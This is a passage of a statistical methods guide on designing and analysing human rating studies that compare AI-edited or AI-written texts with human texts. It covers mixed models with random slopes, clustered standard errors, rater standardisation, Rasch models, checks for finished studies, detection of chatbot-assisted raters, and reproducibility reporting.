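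Across all possible briefs, editing raises clarity by an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of √72, or about 8.5. It therefore makes nearly a third of texts less clear. Another 60 briefs would include a different mix of improved and worsened texts, and repeating the whole study with new briefs and new raters would typically give an estimate about 2 points away from the first.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

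The psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. One experimenter believes that people do better at some task with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite, but in fact there is no difference. Each draws a random list of nouns and verbs and tests many people on it. The first list happens to contain easy nouns and the second easy verbs, so each experimenter gets a significant result in their own favour that is correct for the words tested but not for nouns and verbs in general.

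Recruiting more people makes this worse. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, imagine many laboratories testing whether people react faster to pictures whose file size is an odd number of bytes or an even number. With enough participants, an analysis that ignores the choice of pictures would find a significant difference in almost every laboratory. Half would find faster reactions to the even-sized pictures and half to the odd-sized ones.

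The same problem occurs in the running example. If editing had no effect on average, an analysis that ignored the choice of texts would still report an effect in about 20% of studies with 300 raters, and in about 60% of studies with 3,000 raters and the same number of briefs.

Clark proposed a single test, min F′, that allowed for differences between both people and words. The paper changed practice in psycholinguistics, but many researchers instead ran one test on each person's averages and another on each word's averages, and accepted a result if both were significant. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain why this is too lenient. The first test doesn't allow for differences between words, and the second doesn't allow for people who respond unusually to the treatment, so chance differences of both kinds can make a false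 result significant in both tests. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to show that each test alone could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. They also found that min F′ was very conservative when words, or people's responses to the treatment, varied little.

Most social psychologists continued to ignore the issue. Judd, Westfall and Kenny wrote *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) for them, using the example of studies that show people photographs of Black and White faces to learn about attitudes to the two groups. Such studies sample faces as well as participants. Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommend a mixed model, which estimates how much participants and stimuli each vary and accounts for both in one analysis.

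No statistical model can account for variation that the study didn't sample. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 words. It was right 48.2% of the time with one wording of the question and 76.2% with another that meant the same thing. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same reasoning applies to any study that uses a single editing instruction. Such a study samples only one of the possible instructions, so its standard error can't include the variation between instructions.

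### Two meanings of "fixed"

"Fixed" has two meanings here. In a regression with fixed effects, the researcher estimates a separate constant for each item. When Clark's followers complain that someone "treated the texts as fixed", they mean that the standard error is valid only for those texts. A study can do either without the other. A regression with item constants can support a claim about new briefs if its standard error accounts for variation between texts. An analysis that treats items as random can still understate the uncertainty about new briefs if it lets items differ in difficulty but not in how much they gain from editing.

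It is sometimes right to limit the claim to the texts tested. For example, a company choosing between two finished versions of its 60 help pages only needs to know about those pages, so 0.96 is the correct standard error.

### Random intercepts and random slopes

Instead of estimating 300 rater constants, a mixed model treats leniency as a draw from a population and estimates how widely that population varies. This is a random intercept. A random slope does the same for the effect of editing, which may be larger for some raters or briefs than for others. With two versions, the model in words is:

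*score = average for human-written texts + average effect of editing + rater's leniency + rater's extra liking for edits + brief's level + brief's extra gain from editing + noise*

In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistics program R, this becomes:

```
score ~ edited + (1 + edited | rater) + (1 + edited | item)
```

Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for the intercept and `edited` for the slope. The bar means "varying by". The `edited` outside the brackets stands for the average effect, which the study is designed to estimate. The software's output lists this effect under "fixed effects", a third use of the word.

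A rater's slope is the difference between two tastes, so its variance in the running example is 2 × 25 = 50. A brief's slope is the difference between two text deviations, and its variance is 72. Dividing 72 by the 60 briefs gives 1.20, the variance that accounts for the difference between the two standard errors.

Under Barr and colleagues' rule, raters need a random intercept if they give more than one rating, and a random slope if they rate more than one text of each version. The same rule applies to items. In the running example, each rater scores two texts of each version and each text gets ten ratings, so the model needs both slopes. If each rater saw only one version, a rater slope would be impossible to estimate. If each text got a single rating, its deviation would be part of the noise, and the model wouldn't need an item slope.

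With all three versions, `version` replaces `edited`, and the model has to estimate three variances and three correlations for raters and as many again for items. A more compact form is:

```
score ~ version + (1 | rater) + (1 | rater:version)
        + (1 | item) + (1 | item:version)
```

Here `rater:version` is a rater's taste for a version and `item:version` is a text's own deviation. The model estimates a variance for each of the four terms and for the noise. The running example was built this way, and Frossard and Renaud recommend a similar structure.

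Many researchers include only random intercepts, written `(1 | rater) + (1 | item)`. In the running example, that model would give a standard error of about 0.94, which is nearly right for these 60 briefs but much too small for new ones. Frossard and Renaud describe a published study of make-up and hormone levels whose authors retracted it solely because they had used only random intercepts. Adding the missing terms seriously changed the significance of the main result.

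*Generics in science communication* (2026) analyses 8,618 ratings from 532 people, but only 18 claims, using random intercepts for both participants and claims. For ratings of how far a claim generalises, the predictors under study explained 8.0% of the variance, and adding the differences between people and between claims raised this to 32.6%. The intercepts allow some claims to score higher overall, but they don't allow an effect to differ from claim to claim, which could matter a good deal with 18 items. In the running example, 18 briefs would leave a standard error of at least 2 points however many raters took part.

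### Reading the output of a real study

Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024), in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, published enough of their model's output for a reader to calculate a standard error. They chose 60 film titles that had published synopses and had BART-large, a small language model from 2019, write a new synopsis from each title alone. In the main experiment, 21 management students each read 60 synopses, one for each title, half written by people and half by the model. The students scored each synopsis on six qualities from 0 to 4. The model's synopses averaged 2.11 and the human ones 1.85.

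The mixed model had random intercepts and slopes for both students and titles. It estimated that the AI synopses scored 0.06 lower for creativity, with a standard error of 0.11. That standard error comes from three of the reported variances.

| Source | Reported variance | Contribution to the squared standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Students' tastes for AI synopses | 0.10 | 0.10 / 21 = 0.0048 |
| Titles' differences in the AI effect | 0.19 | 0.19 / 60 = 0.0032 |
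| Noise | 1.29 | 2 × 1.29 / 630 = 0.0041 |
| Total | | 0.0120, or 0.11 squared |

The 630 is the number of creativity ratings for each kind of synopsis. The output also lists intercept variances of 0.21 for students and 0.18 for titles, but these cancel because every student read both kinds of synopsis and every title had both. Marco and colleagues remark that the slope variances are not too large for a scale of 0 to 4, but those variances account for two-thirds of the squared standard error. In a follow-up study, doubling the number of students would lower the standard error to about 0.09, and doubling only the number of titles would lower it slightly less.

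The AI effect on another quality is the AI coefficient plus that quality's interaction term. For readability, the interaction term is +0.60 and the AI synopses scored 0.54 higher in total, nearly five standard errors above zero. They scored 0.21 higher on informativeness and 0.22 higher on attractiveness, but these advantages are only about two standard errors above zero, which is borderline with 21 students.

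The interaction terms warrant more caution. Their standard error is 0.09, which is √(4 × 1.29 / 630), so it reflects only residual noise. The model lets students differ in how much they like AI synopses, but it assumes that each student's extra liking is the same for readability as for creativity. If that assumption is wrong, the evidence that the AI did better on one quality than another is weaker than it looks.

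Another 20 students rated the same synopses knowing who had written each one, and the AI's overall advantage fell from 0.26 to 0.11. Marco and colleagues interpret the drop as bias against AI. Because both groups read the same synopses, variation in the AI's advantage from title to title cancels out of the comparison, but variation from student to student remains. Given the variances above, the standard error of the 0.15 drop is about 0.11, so the drop could easily be chance.

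The study is now too old to be good evidence about current AI writing. The comparison was also uneven, because the human synopses had to describe real films while the model could invent a plot to suit the title. This probably raised the model's scores for relevance, which the students judged by how well the synopsis fitted the title.

### Should a model include every random slope?

For studies that test a hypothesis chosen in advance, Barr and colleagues recommend a "maximal" model, which includes every random effect the design allows. In their simulations, models with only random intercepts often produced far too many false positives when people or items differed in their response to the treatment. Maximal models kept the false-positive rate under control and lost little power, even when there were no such differences.

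They also object to testing each slope and dropping those that aren't significant. A study designed to detect an average effect usually has little power to detect variation in that effect, so this procedure will often drop real slopes. The carryover test has the same weakness. Clark had already considered a version of the test-and-drop procedure with a lenient threshold, such as p < 0.25, and rejected it as unnecessarily risky.

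*Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) and *Balancing Type I error and power in linear mixed models* (2017) take the opposing view that a model should be only as complex as the data can support, because surplus terms can reduce power or stop the software from finding a solution. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of conditions. A study that crosses three versions with two labels has six conditions, so a maximal model has 21 variances and correlations for raters, and 21 more for items if every item appears in all six conditions. Frossard and Renaud found in simulations that structures that were too simple or too complex gave unreliable results, even with only three experimental factors.

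For a comparison of versions, the two sides disagree less than this suggests. With 60 briefs, including an unnecessary item slope does little harm, but omitting a necessary one raises the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Omitting the rater slope raises it only to about 6%, because differences in taste largely average out across 300 raters. With three raters, the rater slope would be the one that mattered. A researcher should therefore keep the slopes for the main comparison, especially for whichever group, items or raters, is small, and simplify the model elsewhere.

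The correlations are the first thing to give up. With two versions, the simpler model is:

```
score ~ edited + (1 | rater) + (0 + edited | rater)
        + (1 | item) + (0 + edited | item)
```

Card and colleagues left the correlations out of their power simulations, partly because of such convergence problems. Barr and colleagues also prefer leaving out correlations to dropping a slope, but warn that the result depends on how the researcher codes the versions. If human-written is 0 and edited is 1, an item's intercept is the level of its human-written text. A draft that is good by luck then has a high intercept and, on average, improves less with editing. In the running example, this produces a correlation of −0.42 between the intercept and the effect of editing. Coding the versions as −½ and +½ makes the intercept the average of the two texts' levels and the correlation zero, so it can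 be left out without harm.

### Fixed effects with clustered standard errors

Economists usually reach the same result by keeping the rater and item constants and changing how they calculate the standard error. A standard error clustered by rater allows any pattern of correlation among one rater's scores, so the scores of someone who likes every edit count as one piece of evidence. Clustering by item does the same for the scores of one brief.

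A comparison of versions needs both. The calculation adds the variance clustered by rater to the variance clustered by item, then subtracts the variance that treats every rating separately, because the other two both include it. In the running example, leaving aside small corrections for estimating the constants, this gives

$$1.04+2.03-0.95=2.12$$

The square root is 1.46, the same as from the mixed model. Clustering only by rater, a natural choice for anyone used to experiments on people, would give 1.02 and a false positive in about 17% of studies with no effect. The researcher should cluster by brief rather than by text, because a draft and its edit probably share some strengths.

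When the researcher assigns texts at random and has plenty of raters and briefs, the choice between the two methods hardly matters. It matters more in other cases:

- **Uneven assignment that isn't random.** Constants are safer here. A mixed model assumes that leniency has nothing to do with which versions a rater read, and it corrects for leniency only in part. If a rater's six scores average 12 points above what their texts would lead one to expect, the model puts that rater's leniency at about 9 points, because some of the 12 is probably luck. When strict raters read more of the edited texts, some of their strictness therefore stays in the estimated effect.
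- **Few items.** Clustered standard errors tend to be too small with few clusters. With ten briefs, an estimate should be about 2.26 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and using the usual 1.96 gives false positives at least 8% of the time. A mixed model can apply a similar correction, but with so few briefs it may estimate the item slope's variance as zero and fall back on the smaller standard error. If each brief's versions had equally lenient raters, a t-test on the ten gaps is simple and hard to get wrong. Otherwise the researcher can limit the claim to the texts tested.
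- **A model that won't converge.** If removing the correlations doesn't help, constants with clustering will nearly always give an answer.
- **Yes-or-no or ordered scores.** A mixed model has the advantage, because it estimates the spread of the raters instead of hundreds of constants, and so avoids the bias that those constants cause in a logit.

A mixed model also reports how much the effect of editing varies from brief to brief, which an average hides.

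### Standardising each rater's scores

Some researchers convert each rater's scores to z-scores before modeling them. This starts by subtracting the rater's average, which is a problem when raters read different mixtures of versions, because the average then reflects the texts as well as the rater.

Suppose Ana, whose leniency is +12, reads five human-written texts and one edited text, while Ben, whose leniency is −12, reads one human-written text and five edited ones. All the texts are average for their version, and the ratings have no noise.

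| | Human-written | AI-edited | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's scores | 72 (five texts) | 76 (one text) | 72.7 |
| Ben's scores | 48 (one text) | 52 (five texts) | 51.3 |
| Ana's scores minus her average | −0.7 | +3.3 | 0 |
| Ben's scores minus his average | −3.3 | +0.7 | 0 |

In the raw scores, the edited texts average 56 and the human-written ones 68, so editing seems to lower scores by 12 points. After the subtraction, the averages are +1.1 and −1.1, so editing seems to raise scores by 2.2 points, a little over half the true effect of 4. Most of the texts Ben read were edited, which raised his average, so subtracting it removes part of the effect of editing along with his strictness.

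A regression with rater constants gives exactly 4 from the same scores. It subtracts each rater's averages from both the score and the version variable, which adjusts for Ben having read mostly edited texts.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second problem, because a rater's standard deviation depends on how varied their texts are as well as on how much of the scale they use. A 4-point improvement becomes 0.8 for a rater whose texts happen to be alike and whose scores have a standard deviation of 5, but 0.2 for a rater with more varied texts and a standard deviation of 20. To correct only for use of the scale, researchers can have everyone score the same calibration texts and standardise by those scores alone. This takes a fair number of calibration texts, so it suits studies in which each rater scores many texts.

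### Rasch models

Examination boards face the same difficulty when different examiners mark different essays. One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which puts the quality of a text and the severity of a rater on a single scale. For a text *n*, a quality being judged *i*, a rater *j* and a grade *k*, the version used by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, is

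$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that the rater gives grade *k* rather than the grade below it. The text's quality, θ, raises these odds. The rater's severity, ρ, lowers them, as does δ, which is larger for rated qualities on which high grades are harder to get. The last term, τ, is the rater's own threshold for that grade. If a text has a quality of 1 and δ and τ are both zero, a rater with a severity of −0.5 who is choosing between those two grades picks the higher one 82% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 picks it half the time.

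Because each rater has their own thresholds, the model, unlike a rater constant, can also describe people who avoid the ends of the scale.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including people, various language models and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. They scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7, giving 6,312 ratings. Where two people had scored the same summary, their agreement was poor to moderate (0.31 to 0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect). Three raters tended to be severe and three lenient, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

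The correction changed the ranking. By raw averages, a model called T5 came first among the language models, followed by one trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. In the Rasch results, two models trained with human feedback took the top places, ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw averages were too high for some systems because their raters were lenient, and too low for others because their raters were harsh.

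Severity may not explain all of this. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a strict rater should have lowered every system's average by about the same amount. The third-placed system had already risen to second in a simpler model without rater terms, which suggests that part of the change comes from replacing averages with log-odds. That step can matter when many summaries score 7, as they did here. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each system, because the data couldn't support a single model for all of them. A rater's estimated severity therefore differs from system to system, and comparing the systems requires a common zero point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

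Rasch models suit studies in which a few raters each score many texts, with enough overlap to link the raters. They suit the running example poorly because each rater gives only six scores. On a seven-point scale, the model would have to estimate a severity and several thresholds for each rater from those six scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, the researcher would first have to group the scores into a few grades. A simpler version with the same thresholds for all raters would be feasible, but it would not correct for how each rater uses the scale.

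Even after correcting for raters, a researcher who wants to make a claim about new briefs has to compare the versions within each brief and base the standard error on how much the differences vary from brief to brief. The correction doesn't make the texts more representative, and a text that is clear by luck still gets a high θ.

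## Checking and judging a finished study

A reader can find many design faults without repeating a study. The checks below work best with a data file that has one row for each rating, although a good methods section is enough for several of them. The order of the checks matters because no statistical model can fix a study whose AI and human texts cover different topics.

### Eight checks

1. Count the texts for each item and version. The running example should give a table of 60 rows and three columns, with a 1 in every cell. If most items appear in only one column, a difference in ratings may come from the topics.
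2. Count the ratings for each text. Ten each is ideal. In a bad study, a few texts have dozens of ratings and many have one or two. Averaging all the ratings then gives a noticeably different result from averaging the texts' own averages.
3. Count how many texts of each version each rater saw. If every rater has zeros for all but one version, leniency doesn't cancel, and the reader should find out whether chance decided who read what.
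4. Look at the rest of each rater's set. Warning signs include two versions of the same brief, sets made up almost entirely of AI text, and instructions that mention AI.
5. Count how often each version appears in each position. The running example has 100 raters in every cell. The worst failure is a study in which everyone reads all the human texts first.
6. Find out which repeated raters and items the standard error allows for. A reader without the data can calculate the standard error that independent ratings would give, which is √(2 × 494/600), or 1.28 points, in the running example. If the reported figure matches that calculation, the analysis probably ignored the repeats.
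7. Estimate the difference between versions separately for each position. With only 100 ratings per version in each position, the highest of the six estimates will typically exceed the lowest by about 7 points through chance alone. A steady trend is more worrying, as is a difference that is missing from the first texts.
8. Repeat the analysis with each rater left out in turn, then each item, and then each writer if some people wrote several texts.

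In the running example, leaving out one brief typically moves the estimate by just under 0.19 points, and the most unusual brief moves it by about half a point. Leaving out the most unusual of the 300 raters moves it by about 0.2. These shifts also provide a standard error, called the jackknife. For *J* briefs it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\hat\beta_{(-j)}-\bar\beta\right)^2}$$

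Here β̂ with the subscript (−*j*) is the estimate without brief *j*, and β̄ is the average of all these estimates. The result is about 1.4 points, close to the 1.46 from the full analysis. Because every term in the sum is positive, the standard error can't be much smaller than the largest single shift. If leaving out one brief or writer moves the estimate by more than the reported standard error, that standard error is too small for a claim about new briefs or writers.

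### Five admissions officers

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* uses 100 essays that answer the same prompt, but each comes from a different applicant, so no essay exists both with and without AI. The researchers instead matched AI users with non-users who had similar profiles, and drew 50 pairs. Matching is a sensible substitute when the essays are real, although people who choose to use AI may differ in ways that a profile doesn't capture. The researchers identified AI use with a detector, GPTZero. It flagged only 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT, so it rarely mistakes human writing for AI, but nobody knows how many AI essays it missed.

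The study passes the next few checks. Four officers rated all 100 essays and the fifth rated 60 (32 human and 28 AI), for 460 ratings in total, four or five per essay. Each officer read the essays in a random order. However, after every essay the officers had to judge how likely it was that AI wrote it, so they knew from the start that the study was about AI.

The main regression relates an officer's quality rating to that officer's suspicion of AI, both on six-point scales. It includes a constant for each officer and clusters the standard errors by applicant. Each extra point of suspicion goes with a quality rating 0.109 points lower (standard error 0.047), after adjustment for an AI model's score of the essay's quality, the detector's verdict and the applicant's background. That standard error reflects the uncertainty from sampling essays but not from sampling officers. With five officers,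 an estimate must be about 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level for officers in general. This estimate would be only 2.3 standard errors from zero even if clustering by officer left the standard error unchanged.

One officer gave nearly every essay a 2 for suspicion, so when the model includes a separate constant for each officer, the estimate depends mainly on the other four. Quality ratings fall most steeply at the answer "very likely AI", which the officers gave only 22 times. Repeating the analysis with each officer left out in turn would show whether one person accounts for much of the fall.

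In the experiment, a randomly chosen AI essay got a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen human one 70% of the time, with a 95% interval from 65% to 75%. A standard formula gives the same interval for 460 independent ratings, so the reported interval probably doesn't account for differences between officers.

Data from five raters can therefore support the claim that these officers, taken together, recognised AI essays better than chance and gave lower marks to essays they suspected. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the low marks, because an officer who finds an essay bland may mark it down and suspect AI for the same reason. A claim about admissions officers in general needs more officers. In the running example, differences in taste among five raters would leave a standard error of √(2 × 25/5), or 3.2 points, however many texts they read.

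The study has strengths. Its raters were staff about to review real applications, and the researchers published each officer's ratings separately, which lets a reader spot the officer who answered 2. The finding that applicants with AI essays were admitted less often comes from actual admissions decisions, so it doesn't depend on these five raters.

### Forty-one documents and one unusual writer

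In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether a warning about AI detection changes how people write. Twenty-one people, all with access to a chatbot, wrote opinion pieces for and against remote work. Twelve saw a notice that a detector would analyse their text. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 choices. A test that treats all the choices as independent gives p = 0.0002.

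Tabach randomised which piece appeared on the left, and split each judge's choices into early, middle and late thirds. Judges picked the unwarned writer's piece 45.9%, 45.7% and 46.0% of the time in those thirds, so there is no sign that they tired or learned. The assignment of writers is weaker, because Tabach warned every second person to arrive instead of choosing at random, and incomplete sessions left 12 warned writers and nine unwarned ones.

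The leave-one-out check changes the result most. One warned writer never sent the chatbot a message, and judges picked this person's two pieces as human 76.5% and 72.4% of the time. Tabach reports that without this writer, the share for unwarned writers rises from 45.87% to 47.89%, which halves its distance from 50%. Judges then picked the unwarned writer in 872 of 1,821 choices, for which the original test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The shift of 2.0 points is nearly twice the standard error, which would be 1.1 points if the choices were independent. Tabach's conclusion that no single document drives the result therefore holds for its direction but not for its statistical significance.

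Dropping this writer permanently would be a mistake, though, because the warning may have persuaded them to write without the chatbot, in which case the two pieces are part of the warning's effect. But the writer might have ignored the chatbot anyway and landed in the warned group by chance, and 21 writers are too few to tell which happened.

The pool of 41 documents limits the study more than the number of judges does. Judges picked some documents 30% of the time and others more than 70%. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the choice of documents would typically move the overall result about 3 points from 50% even if the warning had no effect. The observed 4.1-point difference could therefore easily be due to chance, especially if a writer's two pieces resemble each other.

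Tabach points out that judges picked 15 of the 23 warned documents more than half the time, compared with 5 of the 18 unwarned ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because each document competes only with documents from the other group, so a few very convincing documents in one group lower how often judges pick every document in the other. The result also looks the same for both sides of the remote-work debate, but almost the same people wrote both sets, so the two results aren't independent.

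Tabach acknowledges that the p-value may be too small because judges and documents appear more than once, and plans to fit a mixed model. Tabach also published the rates for individual documents and the result with the unusual writer excluded, so readers can do these calculations themselves.

### Did people do the rating?

A file can pass all eight checks even if some raters pasted the texts into a chatbot and copied its scores. Suppose 8% of the raters in the running example did this, and the chatbot favoured edited texts by 10 points more than people do. The estimated effect of editing would rise from 4 to 4.8.

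The 8% comes from Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, who ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if a person copied survey text and also pasted a passage of at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of the people in the basic survey on Prolific and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same person or group.

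Several common safeguards work badly. Suspected AI users took longer than others (a median of 607 seconds against 372, although the difference could be due to chance), so a minimum reading time won't catch them. Asking people whether they used AI didn't help on Prolific, where nobody admitted it. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, and 14% lacked the typing record, perhaps because those people had tampered with the page.

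Other checks look more promising. When participants were asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said "round" or "circle". Suspected users also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, compared with 91%), possibly because they clicked through it carelessly. A polite request not to use AI is also worth including. None of the 50 Prolific participants who received one was flagged, which was four fewer than without the request, though that difference could be chance.

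Detecting chatbot use requires a slightly different method in rating studies, because a rater who consults a chatbot can type in a number without pasting anything. The researcher can record when raters copy long passages from the texts and ask them to explain one or two of their scores in words, though AI detectors are unreliable on such short answers. The researcher should then report the main result with and without the flagged raters.

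These percentages may already be too low, because the survey took place before browser agents, which can fill in a form unaided, were widely available. In Xu and Malkin's tests with Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI, so asking respondents directly whether they are AI can catch some of them.

### Why evaluations fail to reproduce

Laboratories in the ReproHum project repeat published human evaluations of language software, and many of their results appear in a series of joint exercises called ReproNLP. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, bring together 26 evaluations that laboratories repeated once or twice. Their main measure is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of the mean. They call reproducibility good up to about 10%, medium up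 to about 30% and poor above that. Reproducibility was good for 8 of the 26 evaluations, medium for 13 and poor for 5.

A medium result can still support the original conclusion. In one study, people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from three sources on a five-point scale. The sources averaged 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 in the original, and 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14 in the repeat. Every score fell, as it would with stricter raters, but the order stayed the same. In another study, where two evaluators looked for errors in scientific definitions by three systems, the order changed and the gaps nearly disappeared. Both evaluators found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions in the original, and in 57%, 51% and 54% in the repeat.

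Evaluations with more raters tended to reproduce better. Of the 14 with at least seven raters, 13 had a variation below 23%. Evaluations that compared texts also reproduced better than those that scored them one at a time, with average variations of 16% and 23%. This difference may partly come from the calculation, because scores from comparisons can be negative and researchers add a constant before calculating the percentage, which lowers it. For example, adding 100 turns −6 and 1.44 into 94 and 101.44.

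Attempts to repeat a study often run into problems before anyone rates a text. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, cite a survey of 177 papers in which only about 13% gave enough accessible information to repeat the study with confidence. One team in the 2025 exercise had to recover the original scores by counting pixels in a bar chart. Researchers also make mistakes when they run a study by hand, and Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, recommend automating as much as is practical.

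A repeat study can be useful without copying the original exactly, but missing records limit what it can check. Arvan and Parde had the original outputs and rating page, but recruited raters on Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk and paid them more. The four paraphrasing systems still came out in the same order as in the original study. Arvan and Parde couldn't compare how well the two groups of raters agreed because the original responses were unavailable. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had the raw results of the study they repeated, so they reanalysed those and collected new ones. Both the reanalysis and the new results supported the original conclusions.

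### What to report and share

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 recent papers on long generated texts for 20 details of their human evaluations. Half the papers gave seven or fewer, even though any mention of a detail counted. Most gave the number of texts (85%) and the number of raters (77%), but only about half described the instructions, 29% mentioned payment, and 9% reported statistics such as confidence intervals. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

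To let others repeat a comparison of human and AI text, a report needs to state:

- where the items came from, and which ones the researcher excluded
- who wrote the human texts and under what conditions, and the model, prompts, settings and selection rule behind the AI texts
- how the researcher recruited, paid and screened the raters, and what the raters knew about AI
- the exact instructions, questions and scale, with a picture of the rating page and any practice texts
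- the rule that assigned texts, versions and positions to raters
- the number of ratings per text, and the dropouts and exclusions for each version
- the main model as code, with the raters and items that its standard error allows for

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a template for much of this, and the ReproHum laboratories use a later edition of it.

The data file should have one row per rating. Here are three invented rows from the running example:

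| rater | item | version | position | score | seconds | excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | meter | human | 1 | 71 | 52 | no |
| 017 | pension | edited | 2 | 64 | 58 | no |
| 204 | meter | edited | 5 | 49 | 11 | yes |

The first five columns are enough for nearly all the checks. If one person wrote several texts, the file should also have a column for the writer, since Tabach's result changed most when one writer was left out. Excluded raters should stay in the file, marked as excluded, so others can test whether excluding them affects the results. The rater numbers shouldn't identify anyone. The texts can go in a second file.

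Before collecting ratings, the researcher should preregister the study by posting a dated plan that can't be altered later. The plan specifies one main model, the exclusion rules and the checks. In the running example, the main model could be a regression with rater and item constants and standard errors clustered by both. The researcher could also commit to reporting the first-text analysis whatever the result, along with the lowest and highest estimates from the leave-one-out check. Leaving out each of the 60 briefs and 300 raters, one at a time, produces 360 estimates, and without a plan a researcher could pick whichever one looked best. The researcher can still run unplanned checks if the report identifies them as unplanned.

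The plan should include the analysis script, tested on simulated ratings in the same format as the real file. If the script can't run because the file has no column for position, the researcher can still add one before the first rater starts.
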